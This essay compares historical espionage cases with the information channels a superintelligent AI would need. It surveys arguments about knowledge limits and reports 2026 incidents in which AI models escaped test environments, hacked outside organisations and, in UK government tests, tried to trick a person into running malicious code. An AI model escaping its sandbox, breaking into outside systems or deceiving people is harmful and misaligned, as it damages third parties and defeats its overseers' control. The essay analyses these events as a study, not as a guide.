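| Firing procedure for the SS-4 | Hidden fact | Oleg Penkovsky | Roughly | Unproven |
| Egyptian and Syrian attack, 1973 | Intention | Ashraf Marwan | The danger, yes | Timing of mobilisation, perhaps the outcome on the Golan |
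| Soviet radar designs | Hidden fact | Adolf Tolkachev | No | Decision (American weapons programmes) |
| KGB technology collectors | Hidden fact | Vladimir Vetrov | No | Decision (expulsions) |
| Martial law in Poland, 1981 | Intention, with the date undecided | Ryszard Kukliński | Partly | None, because Washington did not act |
| Soviet fear of attack, 1983 | Belief | Oleg Gordievsky | As a possibility | Decision in London, unproven in Washington |
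| Iraq's germ weapons, 2002 | Hidden fact | A fabricator | The doubts about him, yes; the truth, probably not | Unproven |
| Bin Laden's house, 2011 | Hidden fact | Prisoners, intercepts and surveillance | His presence, yes; the address, no | Decision |
| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Intention, undecided until late | Satellites, intercepts and perhaps agents | Partly | Decision (sanctions and arms) |
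| Maduro's location, 2026 | Hidden fact | Intercepts, hacking and a reported agent | No | Outcome of the raid, probably |

This sample is illustrative and can't show how often access was decisive. Most of these cases are famous because something dramatic happened, and many are known mainly from American, British and Israeli accounts. The grades are also open to argument. Someone who thinks Kennedy would have acted on refugees' reports would lower the grade for the missile sites, and someone who thinks Israel would have lost the Golan without Marwan's warning would raise the grade for Marwan.

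## What channels an AI system would need

Most of the decisive secrets in these cases reached a government through a person, a camera or an interceptor. Some writers on artificial intelligence make a similar point to calm fears about *superintelligence*, meaning an AI system vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. They suggest that a system that cannot get the facts it needs gains less from extra intelligence than people expect.

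### Arguments that knowledge sets the limit

In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in late 2023, the journalist Timothy Lee argues that more computing power can always improve a chess program because chess players see the whole board and the rules never change. Designing a rocket or running a company, he says, also takes knowledge, much of it "locked up in the brains and private databases" of millions of people and organisations. Lee adds that armies and arms makers are unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI system trying to build a robot army.

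His claim is narrower than the title suggests. He thinks it entirely possible that AI systems will surpass people at almost all mental tasks. He denies only that a single system will master so many, so fast, that it can take over the world.

Lee suspected that AI systems would level off near human performance on many tasks once they had learned what people know. That prediction has not held up well. Robert de Neufville (2026) pointed out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by August 2026 AI systems were solving important open problems in mathematics. But mathematics is the subject that a reasoner can explore furthest without any channel, because a proof needs no evidence about the world. Success there does not show that software could deduce where a missile stands.

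Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* Lee was answering, replied that a cleverer designer could choose a design that doesn't depend on unmeasured details, like Lego blocks that click into place. This is a good reply about inventions, because an inventor, like the Soviet bomb-makers, needs only one design that works, but it doesn't help anyone who has to find one particular house in Pakistan.

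Sebastian Benthall (2015) argued in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that a system that predicts by Bayes' rule can improve by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better prior odds, or getting better data. Its accuracy cannot exceed that of a perfect calculation, and its hardware limits its speed. It cannot improve its prior odds by thinking, because a prior is by definition what the system believed before it saw the evidence. Only data has no upper limit, and the system has to interact with the world to get more.

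Benthall was attacking the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which a system keeps improving itself at an accelerating rate. Bostrom had described the rate of improvement as effort divided by resistance:

dI/dt = O / R

If a system's effort *O* grows in proportion to its intelligence *I* and resistance *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate. Benthall thought this could happen if each new source of data or hardware were harder to find than the last. He admitted that this was "not a decisive argument", and in his list of four ways to improve, he marked the difficulty of getting data as unknown.

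The difficulty may not always rise. In espionage, one channel can open many others, as Aldrich Ames did for the KGB.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos theory to argue that no amount of intelligence could reliably predict some things, perhaps including important parts of human behaviour. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten days. Heninger and Johnson also accept that there is "ample headroom" above human ability on many other tasks.

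Chaos limits prediction of the future, but hidden facts that already exist, such as the location of a missile standing in a field, can still be discovered. People can also be influenced even when their behavior is unpredictable. The CIA could not have predicted what Adolf Tolkachev would do a year ahead, but its officers met him regularly and adjusted to what he told them.

### How much a little evidence can yield

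In *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, carrying one bit of information a second. After a month and a half, its people have about four million bits, which form a picture. More pictures follow, ten years apart, and by the fifth the physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

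Yudkowsky accepts that evidence sets a limit, since one bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Picking out one square kilometre of Cuba takes only about 17 bits, though, and a single photograph contains millions. But the bits must bear on the question. He notes that a reasoner learns nothing about a quantity from bits that are uncorrelated with it, so pictures of an apple would not have helped anyone find San Cristóbal.

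The computational physicist and blogger titotal argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that it could not do so from video of the fall. The gravitational pull between two apples is so weak that a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder, so a webcam cannot detect it. Simpler theories would fit the film just as well, such as that the ground pulls on everything or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. More film would not show which theory is right, because frame 2,001 mostly repeats the first 2,000. Henry Cavendish, who first measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, needed a purpose-built apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball.

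The argument about the apple is convincing, but Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be among the hypotheses, and titotal concedes that a real AI system would be far less constrained than one with two or three frames of film. Both agree that observations have to be relevant, but they disagree about how much relevant information people overlook in the observations they already have.

The people in Yudkowsky's story also need channels. They learn a great deal from the pictures but can do nothing with it until they persuade the aliens to connect them to the aliens' internet. They then break into servers and pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix some chemicals.

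### Evidence that nobody has read

Governments hold a great deal of evidence that nobody has read properly. The name that led the CIA to bin Laden's courier sat in its files for five years. During the Second World War the American army copied thousands of enciphered Soviet cables. Its codebreakers learned to read some of them only after the war, which led investigators to Klaus Fuchs in 1949. Faster codebreaking might have exposed him while he was still at Los Alamos.

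The codebreakers could read those cables only because Soviet clerks had used some pages of random key twice. If a clerk enciphers a message with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key, the enciphered text fits every possible message of that length equally well, so no reader, however intelligent, can learn anything from it except its length.

Intelligence services already use software to analyze what they collect. Since 2017 the American military's Project Maven has used it to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Governments publish little about what such software finds, so outsiders have difficulty judging how often it has changed a decision.

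Faster reading also produces false alarms. Suppose a service holds ten million messages, ten of which concern a real plot, and software finds all ten but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 1,010 messages, of which one per cent matter. That is far fewer than ten million, but somebody still has to work out which ten concern the plot, and may need another channel to do so.

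### Where the secrets were recorded

Whether software could replace a spy depends largely on where people kept the secret. Before about 1990, software could not have obtained any of these secrets, because the facts were on paper, on the ground or in people's heads, and no network led to them. The table gives judgements about a comparable secret today, assuming that its owners keep it as such organisations generally do now.

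| Secret | Where it was recorded | Could software alone reach a comparable secret today? |
|---|---|---|
| Allied bomb designs, 1942–45 | Paper in guarded laboratories, scientists' memories | Perhaps, if the files are on a connected network |
| Date of the German invasion, 1941 | Written orders, officers' memories | Partly, because so many units need orders |
| Missile sites in Cuba, 1962 | The ground, and plans in Moscow | Yes, from satellite pictures on public sale |
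| Firing procedure for the SS-4, 1962 | Printed army manuals | Perhaps |
| Egyptian and Syrian attack, 1973 | Orders, and the memories of a small circle | Partly |
| Soviet radar designs, 1979–85 | Paper in an institute's library | Perhaps |
| Soviet leaders' fear, 1983 | Their minds, with KGB instructions as a trace | The instructions, perhaps; the fear, no |
| Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons | A few advisers' memories and some papers | Probably not |
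| Bin Laden's address, 2010 | A few people's memories | Partly, through the courier's telephone |
| Russian plans for Ukraine, 2021 | Orders passing among many officials | Partly, since intercepts carried much of the evidence |
| Maduro's location, 2026 | His guards' and associates' memories, perhaps their devices | Partly, by the CIA's account |

The answers marked "perhaps" depend mainly on whether the owner has connected the files to an outside network. Oleg Penkovsky photographed manuals one page at a time. Manuals now stored as files are much easier to copy in bulk, but an army may keep them on a network with no link to the internet.

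People who expect interception can go back to paper and messengers, as bin Laden did, though this cut him off from most of al-Qaeda. Secrets are easiest to keep from software when only a few people have to know them. Russia could hardly have prepared its invasion of Ukraine by courier in 2021, because too many people needed instructions.

### Networked records and intercepts

An AI system that works for a government can use everything the government's satellites, stations and agents collect. One that acted alone would start with none of these, and the first channel it could reach is networked records. In 2026 AI models showed that they could get into such records without permission.

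In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The disclosure prompted OpenAI's rival Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three in which its models had reached the open internet and hacked an outside organisation, ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports. None of the three victims had noticed. The models' task in each test was to find secret information hidden in another network, which is roughly what a spy does.

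Companies have little reason to invent such embarrassing incidents, so we can safely believe they happened. Anthropic's statement that it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own is harder for outsiders to check. The company had also eased its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. A break-in at a private organisation is only weak evidence about a weapons laboratory whose network has no outside connection.

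By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Legal experts have questioned whether the European Union's AI Act, which exempts research, covers incidents during testing.

Intercepted messages are harder for an AI system to get by itself. Interception requires a receiver or access to the cable, and modern encryption protects the contents of most traffic. The Russian orders of 2021 reached Washington because a state had spent decades and large sums on interception. Software could help that state read the messages sooner, but a system without access to a state's intercepts would have had to find stored copies.

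### Satellite pictures and sensors

Commercial satellite imagery is probably the easiest channel for an AI system to obtain, since it requires only money and an account. In September 1962 American officials argued for weeks about flying one aircraft over Cuba. Companies now sell satellite pictures sharp enough to show a 65-foot trailer, and newspapers printed such pictures of the Russian build-up around Ukraine. Software could also search images of all 110,000 square kilometres of Cuba without an agent's report to narrow the area.

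*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises the possibility that AI systems could one day locate all of a rival's mobile nuclear launchers. Much of the work would be analysis, but sensors would have to watch often enough to catch the launchers moving. Software cannot recognise a launcher that stays in a shed all year, out of the sensors' sight. Even a visible target may be hard to identify, as the man in the Abbottabad courtyard was.

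Some evidence exists only as a physical sample. The first sign of the Soviet atomic test in 1949 was dust on an aircraft's filter, and there was no data to transmit until a chemist had measured the dust. An AI system would need somebody to fly the aircraft, or would have to wait for the result. People who take superintelligence seriously also accept this kind of limit. Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran a research institute concerned with its dangers, reminded readers of a popular essay on the subject that much knowledge comes from interacting with the world.

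### People who are persuaded, paid or deceived

Readers of Lee's essay in Understanding AI objected that an AI system could pay or persuade people to act for it. Lee replied in the comments that it could, but not much faster than a person could. Important information is spread in small pieces through an organisation, and people there will notice if a stranger starts asking several employees oddly specific questions. Lee also thinks that people are most open to persuasion face to face, by someone they trust, and that an AI system would start without any friends.

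The record of espionage supports him in part. Theodore Hall, Penkovsky, Tolkachev and Ashraf Marwan all volunteered, and each approached a government that could pay him, protect him or serve a cause he believed in. An AI system acting alone has no embassy where volunteers could approach it. Recruitment is also slow. Tolkachev waited two years for a meeting.

Face-to-face contact is evidently not essential when the correspondent tells people what they want to hear, since the Germans trusted Juan Pujol's imaginary sub-agents on the basis of letters and radio messages. An AI system could also write to thousands of people at once and would need only a few to answer. An organisation that pieces clues together, as Lee describes, is a real defence, but the CIA took nine years to catch Ames, so this defence can be slow.

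Some AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves, have already tried deception. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested agents from the two companies, their unauthorised actions included trying to trick a person into running malicious code. An attempt in a test is weak evidence of how often such tricks would work on trained staff.

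### AI forecasters and public evidence

Forecasting contests show how far AI systems get with public information alone. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

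| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the latest season is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026 from a different test, in which several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions drawn from prediction markets, one system ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving machines with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The objection is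 fair, and the institute had listed the same caveat, but Good Judgment also earns its money from human forecasters. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus result, in which people and machines answered the same season's questions. De Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people, now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

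These results could bear on the dispute between Lee and Yudkowsky. AI forecasters should pull well ahead of people if people leave most of the useful information in public evidence unused, but both should stay near the same limit if the evidence allows only low accuracy. A tie fits the second view, but it also fits AI that is passing the human level as it improves, and two close seasons are too few to tell which is happening. Like the human tournaments, these contests provide little evidence about the ability to find a hidden missile.

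### Controlled evidence for a machine reader

Better reasoning cannot remove an AI system's doubt about who controls a source, just as it could not for Stalin or the Abwehr. A very capable system might notice inconsistencies that people miss, but a careful deceiver may leave none.

The Anthropic incidents show a milder version of the problem, in which nobody meant to deceive. The models were told that their environment was a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests, and the models treated real organisations' systems as part of the exercise. The older models carried on even after gathering evidence that they were on the open internet, giving a trusted premise more weight than what they could see, as Eli Zeira's analysts did in 1973. The newest model stopped when it found such evidence.

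Someone who runs an AI system can control nearly everything it reads, as the British controlled nearly everything German intelligence heard from its agents in England. The system can check a claim only if it has a second channel that person does not control. But if it suspects deception everywhere, it will discount true reports, as Stalin did. For example, a system that mistakes a real hospital network for a test could do serious harm.

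Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to help deceivers too, by generating elaborate false pictures of a state's intentions or forces. Easy forgery would make the best stolen documents less valuable. If forgeries became so common that the analyst with the stolen attack order thought it only 50 per cent likely to be genuine, instead of 95 per cent, its likelihood ratio would fall from about 3,400 to about 180, and confidence in the date would fall to about 50 per cent. Physical access and long-tested human sources might then matter more.

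### Rival AI projects as secrets

The most advanced AI projects are themselves secrets that rival governments want to learn, and *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that they will. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of a superintelligence, or lose control of one, and that each would sabotage a rival's project to prevent either outcome. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Espionage comes before sabotage, because a state has to know what to attack.

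Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily spot a government compound full of AI chips in the desert. The pictures would not show what the chips were computing, just as pictures of missile trailers in Cuba did not show how long a crew needed to fire. A government would need records or human sources to learn how capable the newest model was, or whether the developers meant to let AI systems take over the research, though the developers might not have decided that yet.

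Capable researchers elsewhere can often discover the ideas behind a new model independently, as they could the physics of the atomic bomb. But no one could deduce the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. A thief who copies the weights has the finished system and needs only chips to run it. Lavrenti Beria, by contrast, received the plan of the plutonium bomb almost four years before he had a bomb.

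In a stand-off that rests on intelligence, states could act on its errors. In 2002 American agencies mistook rocket tubes for centrifuge parts, and in the early 1980s the KGB searched Western car parks for signs of a nuclear attack that nobody was planning. A government that made a similar mistake about a rival's data centre might sabotage an ordinary commercial service, or miss the project it feared. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this danger and want rivals to accept inspections, so that states do not rely on espionage alone when deciding whether to attack. They also suggest that AI inspectors could read a project's code on site and report only whether it kept to the rules, without revealing its secrets. They call the idea speculative, and the inspected state could choose which code the inspector saw.

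Even a well-placed spy can report only what the people in a project know. Until it reviewed its logs in July 2026, Anthropic did not know that its models had broken into three organisations. A spy in the chief executive's office before then could not have reported the break-ins, although the evidence was already in the company's records.
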